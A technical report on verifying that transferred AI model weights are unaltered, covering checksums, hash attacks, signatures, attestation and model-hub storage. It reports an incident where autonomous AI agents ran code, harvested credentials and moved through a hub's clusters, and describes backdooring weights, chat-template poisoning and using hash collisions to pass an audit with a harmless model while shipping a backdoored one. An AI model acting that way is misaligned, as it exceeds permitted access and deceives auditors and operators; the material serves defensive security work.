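# Verifying that transferred model weights have not been altered: checksums, signatures and hardware attestation

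## What has to hold for transferred weights to count as unmodified?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they are stored in very large files. Developers often send these files to companies that will run the model, to laboratories that will test it, or to anyone who downloads them from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. *Sentry* (2025) lists Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope among the commonly used hubs. Recipients want to know that the files they receive are the ones the developer sent.

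People cannot tell whether weights have been altered by looking at them. Google, announcing a software library for signing models, called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights". An attacker could change a few weights or add a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. Some file formats can also contain code that runs when the operator loads the model. A model altered in any of these ways may still answer ordinary questions as it did before. Receivers therefore check indirectly, by computing a short value from the files they got and comparing it with the value the genuine files should give. Every method, from a checksum on a download page to a report signed by a processor, is a version of this comparison.

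### The files in a release

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers) and sends it through a public hub to an operator, a company that will run it for customers. Each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights total 140 GB.

Published models commonly use two bytes per number. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* lists BLOOM, an older and larger open model, at 176,247,271,424 numbers and 352,494,542,848 bytes, which is exactly two bytes per number. The example's size is also ordinary. Swiss AI's *Apertus-70B-2509*, an open model, has 70 billion parameters in a two-byte format, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports an updated version from July 2026.

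A real release of this size contains more than weights. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists the files in a copy of a model from Meta. The weights fill thirty files, called shards, most between 4.3 and 4.7 GB. They total about 141 GB if the listing uses binary gigabytes of 1.07 billion bytes, as it appears to. The release also includes much smaller files. An index records which shard holds each block of numbers, and an 873-byte configuration file describes the shape of the model. The tokenizer files, the largest of which is 16.4 MB, determine how software splits text into the pieces that the model takes as input.

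The chat template is another component that is easy to overlook. It is a short pattern that software wraps around a user's message before the model processes it, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. It is usually stored in the tokenizer's configuration or in its own small file. Every conversation passes through the template, so an attacker who edits it can insert text into all of them without changing the 140 GB of weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on the template that works because publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings. According to the paper, the attack fails if the defender signs the whole bundle and verifies all of it when the model runs.

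Checking only some of the weights can also miss a change. *BadEngram* (2026) describes an attack on models with an additional memory component. The attack installs a backdoor by changing only the six blocks of numbers that feed this memory into the rest of the model. It leaves the memory table unchanged, so an operator who checked only the table would find nothing wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter example, then, establishing that the weights arrived unmodified is useful only as part of establishing that every file in the release did, with none missing or added.

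### Checksums, hashes, signatures and attestations

A checksum is any short value computed from a file to compare two copies of it. Simple checksums are good at detecting accidental changes, but many do nothing to stop someone from constructing a different file with the same checksum.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum with three properties that matter here, listed by Krzyzanowski (2023) in *Security in Distributed Systems*: an input of any length gives an output of fixed length, the same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. The output is called a digest. SHA-256, the most widely used hash for model files, produces a 32-byte digest whether the file holds one sentence or a 4.6 GB shard. A manifest lists every file in a release with its digest. For thirty shards, the digests take up 960 bytes in total.

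A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Developers sign a digest or a manifest because a signature over those few bytes covers all 140 GB of weights. Code signing applies the same technique to programs, and the operating system or loader refuses to run a program whose signature fails the check.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check a machine rather than a file. The machine's processor signs a report of what the machine has loaded and sends it to that party. The entries in the report are measurements, which are digests of software or data. The hardware records them itself, or they are recorded by software that the hardware has already measured. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document,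 that the purpose is to let one end of a connection know whether the other is in "an intended operating state".

### Four things every check rests on

Suppose the operator downloads the first shard, computes its SHA-256 digest and finds that it matches the one displayed on the hub. The Hugging Face page *Llama-3-70B / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors*, for example, shows a SHA-256 digest for a 4.58 GB shard uploaded by a user named v2ray. The operator concludes from the match that the shard is genuine. That conclusion depends on four separate things.

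The check depends on four things. The first is the data, the bytes that the operator's machine read from its disk. The second is the reference value, the digest that the operator believes belongs to the genuine file. The third is the checker, which includes both the program that computed the digest and reported a match and the machine that ran it. The fourth is the operator's basis for trusting the reference value. In this case that is only the hub's web page, so the operator is trusting everyone who can change the page. If the developer had signed the digest, the operator would instead rely on the developer's public key and on their reason for believing that the key is the developer's.

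The check is only as strong as the weakest of the four. No one is known to be able to forge a SHA-256 digest, but this gives little protection if an intruder can log in to the developer's account on the hub and post a new file with a new digest. A longer hash would not help, because the weakness is in how the digest is authenticated.

A reference value can also cover less than its name suggests. The PaddleNLP listing includes a file called checklist.chk alongside the thirty weight shards, but at 528 bytes it is too small to hold a SHA-256 digest for every shard, which would take at least 960 bytes. The file is also in the same folder as the shards, so anyone able to replace a shard could probably replace the checklist too.

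The IETF attestation architecture defines separate roles for several of these jobs. A Reference Value Provider supplies the expected values, a Verifier compares the evidence with them, and an Endorser vouches for the hardware that produced the evidence. Naming the roles shows when one party fills several of them. In the hub example, one company stores the data, publishes the reference value and is the only party vouching for it.

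### A ladder of adversaries

How much the four parts must withstand depends on who might interfere with them. Six cases cover the possibilities, and the first involves no adversary.

| Rung | What happens | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random damage | A faulty disk flips one of the 1.12 trillion bits in the weights |
| 1 | An attacker alters the data | Someone swaps a shard on the hub, while the developer's digests sit on another site that the attacker cannot reach |
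| 2 | An attacker also alters the reference value | An intruder replaces a shard and the digest displayed beside it |
| 3 | An attacker controls the signing key or the release process | An employee of the developer changes the weights before the company signs them |
| 4 | An attacker alters the checker | Malicious software on the operator's machine reports a match for any file |
| 5 | An attacker alters the weights after the check | An intruder edits a shard on the operator's disk, or the numbers in memory, once the check has passed |

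The rungs are numbered by the part under attack, so a higher rung is not always harder to reach. An attacker on rung 3 has to compromise the developer, while one on rung 4 only has to control the operator's machine and needs no key or access to the hub. If the operator is careless, this may well be easier than reaching rung 2 through the hub.

The best recent evidence of how near rung 2 might be comes from Hugging Face, the largest public hub. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an autonomous system of AI agents ran code on a data-processing machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend in July. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. It did not say whether the stolen credentials would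 have permitted such tampering, so the incident falls short of an attack on rung 2. But an operator who compares a shard with the digest on the hub's own page is assuming that nobody can break into the hub, and the incident makes that assumption hard to defend.

*BadEngram* directly tests what a signed manifest achieves on rung 1. Its verifier authenticates the manifest, recomputes every digest and rejects any file that is missing, extra or changed. It accepted the genuine signed model, rejected the copy altered by the attack and flagged exactly the six blocks that had changed. According to the paper, the verifier cannot detect files that were already malicious when the producer signed them, a compromised signing system or build process, or changes to the running model after verification. The first two belong to rung 3 and the last to rung 5.

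On both of those rungs, it matters when the model is signed and when it is checked. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, distinguishes a claim that the developer signs at the end of training from the same claim signed at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. For the recipient, it recommends a check immediately after download and ideally another just before the machine loads the model from disk into memory. The second check leaves a rung 5 attacker less opportunity, but the numbers can still be changed once they are in memory. Many operators may not run these checks, and an unchecked signature stops none of these attackers. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres fetch models, notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue but that enforcement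 on the serving side "remains manual".

### Integrity, authenticity and safety

The claim that a model "passed verification" can mean any of three things, and some methods support more of these meanings than others.

Integrity means that the transferred bytes are identical to those used to compute the reference value. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-bigtensor*, by the Hugging Face user jsulz, merges all the weight files of Llama 3.3 70B into a single file for convenience. By that description, the 70.6 billion numbers are unchanged, but the merged file cannot match the digest of any original shard. A quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, also fails the comparison. A mismatch therefore proves that the bytes differ, but not whether the cause was an attack, a fault or a deliberate conversion.

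Weights are authentic if they come from the party whose name is on them. A matching digest does not establish this by itself, because an attacker can supply both a file and its digest. A signature can establish it if the signing key belongs to the developer and nobody else has used it.

The third claim is that the model is safe to use, and none of the methods can verify this. Suppose someone planted poisoned documents in the developer's training data, and the model learned a backdoor from them. The developer signs the release without knowing about the backdoor. Every digest matches and the signature is valid, because the operator has received a bit-for-bit copy of the model the developer made. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and its data.

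Its paper does allow a producer to sign statements about a model, such as a test score. The signature proves that the producer made the statement, but the consumer still has to trust the producer that the score is true. The paper's remedy for a false claim is for the consumer to trust that producer less afterwards.

Even specialists often use looser wording. Google's announcement assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, and concludes that signing and checking at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". This is true if trust means only that the model is the one that came out of training. It does not extend to how the model will behave, because uncompromised infrastructure can still be used to train a model on bad data.

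Identical bytes do not guarantee that a model runs under the same conditions. Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that the software that loads a stored model can change while the model itself stays the same. Her tool therefore records details of that software alongside the model's digest and compares both before loading. She presents it as a complement to malicious-model detection, which it does not attempt.

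An operator who wants evidence that a model is safe has to test it or rely on somebody who has. Integrity still matters, because test results apply to the operator's 140 GB of weights only if the testers examined the same bytes.

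## What does a matching checksum prove?

Suppose an operator computes the checksum of a downloaded 4.6 GB shard and it matches the reference value. Suppose for now that the reference value came from the developer and that the operator's machine computes and compares correctly. What the match proves then depends only on the checksum function. With some functions, a match is excellent evidence that a faulty disk didn't corrupt the file but no evidence that nobody forged it. MD5, an older cryptographic hash, gives no protection against a dishonest developer, but as far as anyone knows it still detects a stranger's changes to an honest developer's files.

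### CRC-32 and accidental damage

The simplest checksum adds up the bytes. *Integrity*, a textbook chapter on network security, gives an example in which the characters of an IOU are arranged in four columns and each column is added up. Changing "IOU100.99BOB" to "IOU900.19BOB" increases Bob's debt by about $800 but leaves the checksum the same, because the 1 and the 9 only trade places within a column.

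Cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) detect damage much better. A CRC treats the whole file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor and keeps the remainder. The division replaces the subtraction in ordinary long division with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so there is no carrying. CRC-32, the most popular version, leaves a 32-bit remainder. Google's *CRC-32* reports that Zip and Gzip archives, PNG images, Ethernet networks and SATA disk connections all use it, and that some file systems use a variant with a different divisor.

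CRC-32 detects any single flipped bit and any run of errors that fits within 32 consecutive bits, which is useful because line noise and disk defects tend to damage neighbouring bits together. It can miss two isolated flips only if they lie an exact multiple of 2^32 − 1 bits apart, which requires a file larger than about 537 MB. When damage is more extensive, the checksum is close to a random 32-bit number, so a damaged file passes about once in 2^32 (4.3 billion) cases. If all thirty shards of the release arrived scrambled on every attempt, the operator would have to download the release about 143 million times before expecting one scrambled shard to pass. CRC-32 is therefore more than adequate for rung 0 of the ladder, where the only threat is random damage.

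### How a forger restores a CRC

The arithmetic that makes a CRC quick to compute also makes it useless against forgery. For any three files a, b and c of equal length,

crc(a xor b xor c) = crc(a) xor crc(b) xor crc(c)

where xor combines the files bit by bit. Mathematicians call a function of this kind affine. The rule needs three files because CRC-32 mixes fixed constants into every result. With two files on the right-hand side the constants would cancel, and with three files one copy is left on each side.

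Let a be the genuine shard, b a file with a 1 at each bit the attacker wants to flip and 0 elsewhere, and c a file of zeros, all the same length. Then a xor b xor c is the altered shard, and its CRC differs from the genuine one by crc(b) xor crc(c). This difference doesn't depend on the weights, so an attacker can work out the effect of flipping any bit from its position alone. The effects of several flips combine by XOR.

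For example, suppose a toy file holds four 3-bit weights, 3, 6, 5 and 2, or 011 110 101 010 in binary. Its 3-bit CRC, using the divisor 1011 and no added constants, is 110. The attacker wants to raise the first weight from 3 to 7 by flipping its top bit, and will accept changes to the lowest bit of any weight.

| Bit flipped | Effect on the 3-bit CRC |
|---|---|
| Top bit of weight 1 | 001 |
| Lowest bit of weight 1 | 111 |
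| Lowest bit of weight 2 | 100 |
| Lowest bit of weight 3 | 101 |
| Lowest bit of weight 4 | 011 |

Flipping the top bit changes the CRC by 001, so the attacker must also flip a set of lowest bits whose combined effect is 001, which cancels the change. The lowest bits of weights 2 and 3 work, since 100 xor 101 = 001. The file becomes 111 111 100 010, or 7, 7, 4 and 2, and its CRC is 110 again. The first weight has more than doubled, while weights 2 and 3 have each changed by one. In general, the attacker solves three linear equations, one for each bit of the CRC, with one unknown for each bit that is free to change. Here there are four unknowns, so there is a second solution, which flips the lowest bits of weights 1, 3 and 4.

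With CRC-32, the attacker has 32 linear equations to solve. In *Reversing CRC*, Stigge, Plötz and colleagues (2006) gave a method for giving a file any chosen CRC-32 by setting 32 consecutive bits anywhere in it. The method needs only one pass through the file, working forwards from the beginning and backwards from the end. They suspected that the 32 bits could be scattered, but left this as a research question. The approach in Nayuki's *Forcing a file’s CRC to any value* works for bits that are not consecutive, and for systems of equations with more than one solution. A longer CRC would hardly help, because a computer can also solve the 64 linear equations for CRC-64 in an instant.

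A CRC-32 is unusually easy to forge for a weight file because small changes to the weights do little harm. Scattered changes to a contract would show up as misspelt words, and in a program they might cause a crash. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format for weights, flipping the lowest bit changes a number by less than 1 percent. Publishers discard far more precision than that when they quantize a model, and quantized models remain useful. A 4.6 GB shard contains about 2.3 billion of these lowest bits, and the attacker has only 32 equations to satisfy. Two flips should nearly always be enough, because 2.3 billion bits form more than 10^18 pairs and a CRC-32 can change in only 4.3 billion ways. Someone who has edited a shard to add a backdoor could therefore restore its CRC-32 by flipping the lowest bit of two other weights. On rung 1, where an attacker alters the data but cannot change the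 reference value, a matching CRC-32 is no evidence that the weights are unaltered.

### What a cryptographic hash has to resist

Cryptographers want a hash function to have three properties. Preimage resistance means that, given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest, even if they can choose both.

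The word "feasibly" is necessary in these definitions because other files with the same digest do exist. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, and there are about 2^(37 billion) possible files the size of one shard, so a vast number of other shards must share the genuine one's digest. The checksum offers protection only because nobody knows how to find any of these other shards.

An attacker with no better method has to search for a second preimage by trying altered shards until one matches the original's digest. Each attempt has one chance in 2^n of matching, where n is the number of bits in the digest, so the search takes about 2^n attempts, or 2^256 for SHA-256. Finding a preimage by the same method takes about as many attempts.

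Finding a collision takes much less computation, because any two of the attacker's files can match. If someone computes the digests of q different files, there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly q²/2, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of matches is about q²/2^(n+1), which reaches one when q is about 1.4 × 2^(n/2). This is called the birthday bound, after the puzzle in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

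Among about 77,000 unrelated files, there is an even chance that at least two share the same 32-bit checksum. With SHA-256, reaching similar odds would take about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, digests. A billion machines each computing a billion digests a second would need about 11 trillion years to produce that many.

Very large files slightly weaken second-preimage resistance. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all process a file in 64-byte blocks and carry an intermediate value from each block to the next. An attacker who reaches any of the genuine file's intermediate values can append the rest of the genuine file from that point, so a longer file offers more targets. The functions also hash the file's length at the end, which should prevent this, but *Second Preimages on n-bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2004) describes a way around it. For an n-bit hash and a file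 of 2^k blocks, the attack takes about k × 2^(n/2+1) + 2^(n−k+1) steps.

If the developer put all 140 GB of weights into a single file, the file would have about 2^31 blocks. The formula then gives about 2^226 steps for SHA-256 instead of 2^256. This is about a billion times fewer steps, but still about 2^98 times more than finding a collision by brute force.

### MD5 and SHA-1

MD5 produces a 128-bit digest, so its birthday bound is 2^64. Ron Rivest, who designed MD5, conjectured that finding a collision would take about that many operations and finding a preimage about 2^128. *Integrity*, written when MD5 was in wide use, reports these figures and adds, "No one has argued with this claim."

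Half of the claim failed in 2004, when Wang and Yu produced two different 128-byte messages with the same MD5 digest. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues (2009) reported in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* that finding a collision took only about 2^16 runs of the function that MD5 applies to each block, which took under a second on one core of an ordinary computer.

Collisions of this basic type are of limited use to an attacker because the two files must be identical except for a short stretch, 128 bytes in MD5's case, and the attacker has little control over its contents. A chosen-prefix collision is far more dangerous because the attacker can pick two different beginnings and compute a short continuation for each that makes the digests match. Anything can follow, as long as it is the same in both files.

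Stevens and colleagues used a chosen-prefix collision to attack the certificates that prove websites' identities. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest and had a commercial certificate authority sign the legitimate one. Because the authority had signed only the digest, its signature was also valid for the rogue certificate, which let its holders issue certificates themselves. The construction could run in about 2^49 steps.

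SHA-1 was also broken, but more slowly. It has a 160-bit digest and a birthday bound of 2^80. By the mid-2000s, cryptographers had a theoretical attack estimated to take 2^69 steps, and the US standards agency NIST withdrew its approval of SHA-1 in 2011. No actual collision appeared until 2017, when *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* presented one with a beginning chosen so that an attacker could use the collision to make two distinct PDF documents. Krzyzanowski says finding it took more than 9 quintillion SHA-1 computations.

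Three years later, *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, by Leurent and Peyrin, reduced the work needed to 2^61.2 computations for an ordinary collision and 2^63.4 for a chosen-prefix one. Renting the graphics processors would have cost about $11,000 and $45,000 at the prices of the time. Leurent and Peyrin carried out the chosen-prefix attack on 900 processors over two months. They paid $75,000, partly because prices were higher when they ran it and partly because they lost some time in preparation. The attack produced two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages. The keys bore different names, but a third party's signature on one was also valid for the other. Leurent and Peyrin expected the price to keep falling. They also noted that Git, the version-control system that stores much of the world's software, was built on SHA-1.

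Leurent and Peyrin estimated that creating two files with the same MD5 digest and the same SHA-1 digest would cost $720,000. Publishing both digests therefore gives much less protection against collisions than their combined length of 288 bits suggests, since that length would put the birthday bound at 2^144.

The other half of Rivest's claim has held up surprisingly well. An attack from 2009 finds an MD5 preimage in about 2^123.4 steps, and *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement on earlier results. In its original form, the 2009 attack produced only files of more than 2^32 blocks, or at least 275 GB. That is about twice the size of the whole release in the example, so an operator who glanced at the file size would notice. For a 140 GB target, the long-file attack takes fewer steps than the 2009 attack, about 2^98, but that is still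 some 26 billion times as many as Leurent and Peyrin's chosen-prefix attack takes.

| Function | Digest | Cheapest known collision | Second preimage for a single 140 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-32 | 32 bits | Immediate, by linear equations | Immediate, by linear equations |
| MD5 | 128 bits | About 2^16 steps, under a second | About 2^98 steps |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | About 2^61 steps, $11,000 in 2020 | About 2^130 steps |
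| SHA-256 | 256 bits | About 2^128 steps | About 2^226 steps |

The long-file figures come from applying Kelsey and Schneier's formula to a file of 2^31 blocks. Each shard of a divided release has fewer blocks, so finding a different file with the same checksum would take somewhat more computation.

### Outsiders and dishonest publishers

The difference between the last two columns determines which attackers each function can stop. An outsider who breaks into the hub to replace an honest developer's shard has to find a different file that matches the genuine file's existing digest. Such a file is called a second preimage, and nobody can find one for MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256. An MD5 match is therefore still decent evidence on rung 1, but there is no good reason to rely on it when SHA-256 is freely available.

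A dishonest publisher has a much easier task because it only needs a collision, which is two files with the same digest. Before anyone has seen a digest, it can prepare both files together, adjusting each until their digests match.

Chosen-prefix collisions would let the two files differ almost everywhere. Leurent and Peyrin's attack adds at most ten blocks (640 bytes) to each file, the space of 320 two-byte weights in a shard of 2.3 billion. The published demonstrations involved certificates, PDF documents and keys. It is an inference that the attack would also work on a model, but a fairly safe one, because the attack operates on bytes regardless of what they represent.

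In an ordinary transfer, the publisher gains nothing by making two files with the same digest. A publisher who wants to give the operator a model with a backdoor can publish that model's true digest, and the check will succeed. Two files with the same digest become useful when someone else has assessed one of them and identified it by its digest, because the assessment then appears to cover the other file too.

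Say the operator will deploy the 70-billion-parameter model only after an outside auditor has tested it. The developer prepares a harmless version and a version with a backdoor, and gives them the same SHA-1 digests. The auditor tests the harmless version and lists its digests in a public report. The developer then sends the other version to the operator, who computes the digests, finds them in the report and concludes that the auditor tested these very weights. Nobody has touched the reference values and every program has worked as intended. If the backdoor fits in one shard, the developer needs one collision. If the two versions differ in all thirty shards, the developer needs thirty, which would come to about $1.35 million at Leurent and Peyrin's price. (Hardware attestation, which can tie an audit to the weights a machine has loaded, would not help here, since its measurements are digests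 too.)

The same trick works wherever one person examines a file and another receives it. A customer might test a sample model and later accept delivery of a different one with the same digest. An employee might submit one model for a company's internal safety review and release another. A publisher might release the harmless version to the public, where researchers may study it, and send the altered version to one chosen customer, and both groups would check their files against the same digest.

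Here, the publisher is whoever decides the exact bytes of the file. A volunteer who quantizes someone else's model and uploads the result has created new files, and could have created them in colliding pairs. Even an outsider can exploit a collision by persuading an honest party to adopt a file the outsider prepared, as the certificate authority did when it signed what Stevens and colleagues submitted. The attackers had to predict the serial number and validity period that the authority would insert, because a collision works only for the exact bytes used to compute it. An honest party can therefore spoil a collision prepared in advance by making an unpredictable change early in the file before anyone hashes it.

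### How far SHA-256 can be trusted

SHA-256 appears to be sound against both the outsider and the publisher, since many capable people have tried to break it and have broken only weakened versions. It mixes each block in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by how many steps they can defeat. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes its result as far from a threat to the full function. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the record for practical collisions to 35 steps in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*.

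Shortly afterwards, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on 36 steps of SHA-256 that takes about 2^58.1 operations, few enough to make an actual collision feasible. Attacking 38 steps takes 2^104.3 operations. The method gives no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256, and the title refers to a result for the related SHA-512. Preimage attacks cover more steps, up to 47 in the work of Guo and colleagues, but they are theoretical.

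Extending practical collisions by four steps is quick progress for this field, where the previous advance was three steps and took over a decade. Still, going from 36 to 38 steps multiplied the computation needed by about 2^46, and SHA-256 has another 26 steps beyond that. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut through all 64 steps, and people were once confident in MD5 too. A sudden break of SHA-256 is possible, but nothing published suggests that one is close. If MD5 is any guide, honest developers' files would also stay safe from outsiders for many years after a break of SHA-256's collision resistance.

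If a shard's SHA-256 digest matches an honest reference value, the operator can conclude that the shard is bit for bit the file from which the developer computed that value, whether it came from the developer, a public hub or a stranger's hard disk. This conclusion could be wrong only if someone had done a computation of at least 2^128 steps or found a method unknown to the public. If an auditor computed the reference value from the files they tested, the operator can also conclude that the auditor tested this same file, even if the developer was trying to deceive them both.

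The operator has to compare the whole digest to get this assurance. People who check digests by eye often look at only the first few characters, and the first eight of SHA-256's 64 hexadecimal characters contain only 32 bits. An outsider can produce a file that matches those eight after about 4.3 billion attempts, which a modern computer can do quickly, and a dishonest publisher can prepare two files that share them after about 77,000. A match covers only one file, so the operator has to repeat the comparison for the rest of the release. It is also reliable only if nobody has replaced the reference value.

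## What if the attacker can also replace the published checksum?

On rung 2 of the ladder, the attacker controls both the file and the digest displayed beside it. The attacker alters a shard, computes the SHA-256 digest of the altered shard, and replaces the genuine pair with these. When the operator downloads the shard and computes its digest, the result matches the value on the page exactly. SHA-256 has worked as designed, but the match shows only that the operator received the file the attacker meant to send.

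An intruder who uploads altered weights through the developer's model hub account may not have to compute the new digest, because the upload software does so and the hub displays the result, as it would for any upload.

### The Linux Mint breach

Something very like this happened to Linux Mint, a popular free operating system, in February 2016. Intruders broke into the project's website through its blogging software and pointed the download links to a backdoored copy of the system. Hundreds of people downloaded that copy on 20 February, according to *Hacked Linux Mint*, a case summary from the software industry foundation CNCF. An update to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reports that the hacker also changed the checksum on the website so that the altered download would match it.

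Clement Lefebvre, who leads Linux Mint, told worried users beneath the project's announcement that people had raised the alarm quickly because they could find contradicting MD5 values. He said this was mostly because the values were in many places. Several users asked why the site did not use HTTPS, which encrypts a connection and proves which website is at the other end. Lefebvre answered that it would not have helped, since visitors would have received the same false information. HTTPS stops someone on the network from changing a page on its way to the reader, but here the intruders had changed the page itself.

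The site's list of mirrors, which are other organisations' servers holding copies of the same files, did not help either. A visitor in New Zealand tried the links for the University of Canterbury and Xnet and got the same altered file from both. OODA Loop's *hacker explains how he put backdoor in hundreds of linux mint downloads* (2016) summarises an interview in which the hacker described deciding to replace all the mirrors on the site. Because the links were all on one web page, they did not give visitors independent sources. According to the project, people who had downloaded the system by a direct link or through a file-sharing network were safe.

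After Lefebvre published the correct MD5 values on the project's blog, a reader asked how anyone could know they were genuine. Lefebvre pointed to copies on an Irish server, stored with signed SHA-256 digests. The project had been signing its checksums for some time, but Lee found in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* that the download page did not mention the signatures. CNCF reports that the attackers never obtained the developers' keys, so anyone who knew about the signatures and checked them would have caught the substitution.

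Lee mainly argues that comparing a file with a checksum from the same website is insecure, even with SHA-256, and the breach supports this. He also claims that it would not be difficult to make a backdoored copy with the same MD5 digest as the genuine file. This is wrong, because an outsider would need a second preimage, which nobody can find for MD5. The intruders did not need one, since they could edit the page.

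### Getting the reference value from somewhere else

The remedy is to get the reference value from a source the attacker does not control. There are several ways to do this, and each requires the attacker to compromise more than the hub.

| Where the reference value comes from | What the attacker needs besides the hub |
|---|---|
| The page beside the file | Nothing |
| A second channel, such as the developer's own website | Control of that channel when the operator consults it |
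| The operator's record of an earlier download (pinning) | Access to that record, or control of the hub at the earlier date |
| Several independent mirrors | Control of every mirror the operator consults |
| A digest made with a secret key (MAC) | The key, from the developer or the operator |

A second channel needs to carry only 64 characters. The developer can write a manifest for the whole release, covering all thirty shards, the tokenizer and the chat template, and compute one SHA-256 digest of it. The developer can then print the 64-character digest in a contract or read it out over the telephone. The operator checks the manifest against the digest and then checks every file against the manifest.

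The second channel must be one that an attacker can't compromise by the same means as the first. If one employee's laptop holds the passwords for both the developer's hub account and its website, someone who steals the laptop can change the checksum in both places, and the operator will see two matching but false values. The operator also has to find the second channel independently of the first, because an attacker who can edit the hub page can point its "official checksums" link to a site they control.

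Pinning means recording a digest once and requiring every later download to match it. If the operator downloaded the model in June and kept the digests, an intruder who alters the hub's copy in July cannot make the July download match. Pinning takes little effort, needs no help from the developer, and suits operators who repeatedly fetch the same model for new machines. But it only proves that the file hasn't changed since the first download, so if the June copy was already altered, the operator has pinned the altered version. Pinning also can't verify an update from the developer, because the new digest is supposed to differ from the old one. The operator needs some other reason to trust the new digest.

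The record has to contain the model's digest, not just its name. Unit 42, a security research group, describes a flaw it calls Model Namespace Reuse. After an owner deletes or transfers a model, someone else can take over the abandoned name and put a different model there, and software that fetches the model by name can then receive the replacement. The researchers found the problem in Microsoft's and Google's model platforms and in thousands of open-source projects.

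Comparing digests from several mirrors can make an attack much harder if the mirrors are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling any given mirror. If the operator compares digests from three independent mirrors, the chance that the attacker controls all three is one in a million. But if the operator finds all three through one page, the attacker needs to compromise only that page, as happened with Linux Mint's website. Mirrors also copy their files from a common origin, so an alteration made there before the copying spreads to all of them, and their digests still match. If the attacker controls only some of the mirrors, the digests may disagree. The operator can't tell from this which copy is genuine, but has good reason not to load any of them.

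### A digest with a secret key

If the developer and the operator already have a private relationship, they can use a message authentication code (MAC), even when the files travel through a public hub. A MAC is a short value computed from the file and a secret key. Krzyzanowski presents it as the answer to this attack. Anyone who alters the file can compute a new digest for it, but they need the key to compute a new MAC.

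The key has to go into the calculation carefully, because a SHA-256 digest is just the last of the intermediate values that the function carries from block to block. If the developer simply put the key in front of the file and hashed the two together, an attacker who saw the result could resume the calculation where it stopped. The attacker could then add data to the end of the file and produce a valid code for the longer version without ever learning the key. The standard construction, HMAC, prevents this by hashing twice:

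HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the file, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from the secret key K. The outer hash hides the intermediate value that the attacker would need.

The developer and the operator agree on a MAC key once, perhaps when they sign their contract, and can use it for every later release, whereas plain digests would require the second channel each time. However, anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If the developer gave a thousand customers the same key, a leak from any of them would let the attacker forge releases to all the others. A separate key for each customer would fix that, but it cannot work for a model that anyone may download. The operator also cannot use a MAC to prove to a court or an auditor that the developer sent a particular file, because the operator could have made the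 MAC itself. Digital signatures avoid both problems by using different keys for making the value and for checking it.

### What a model hub records

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by the hash of a record that includes the previous commit's identifier and a hash covering all the files in the new version. Changing one character of the chat template therefore changes the identifier. The hub's identifiers are 40 hexadecimal characters long, the length of a SHA-1 digest. SHA-1 is still adequate against an outsider but not against a dishonest publisher.

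Weights are too large for Git to handle well. An extension called Git Large File Storage (LFS) stores each shard separately and replaces it in the repository with a small text file called a pointer, which contains the shard's size and SHA-256 digest. The commit identifier depends on the pointers, and each pointer depends on its shard, so the 40-character identifier written down in June is enough to check all 140 GB for changes.

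Hugging Face's newer storage system, Xet, splits each shard into chunks of around 64 kilobytes to avoid storing or sending the same chunk twice. It identifies each chunk by a hash based on the BLAKE3 function and combines these hashes in a tree to give one value for the whole shard. An ordinary SHA-256 program won't produce that value, but the hub still lists a SHA-256 digest of the complete file, which an operator can compare against instead.

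The download tool determines how much of this the operator's own machine checks. Git recomputes the identifiers of what it receives, and its LFS extension recomputes the SHA-256 digest of each shard. Hugging Face's Python client, which many people use instead, has by default compared the size of a file downloaded over the web with the size reported by the hub. It names the local copy after the hub's digest without hashing the finished file, so someone who sees the right digest as a filename in the download folder might easily conclude that the client had verified the file. Recent versions include a separate command that recomputes the digests, but it compares them with reference values from the hub.

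Requesting a particular commit therefore protects against only some attackers. If an intruder has only the developer's password and uploads an altered shard, the change creates a new commit, and an operator who requests the old one still gets the old files. If a stranger has taken over an abandoned name, the request will normally fail. But an intruder who has broken into the hub's storage could send different bytes for the same commit, and the operator would notice only by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with values recorded earlier.

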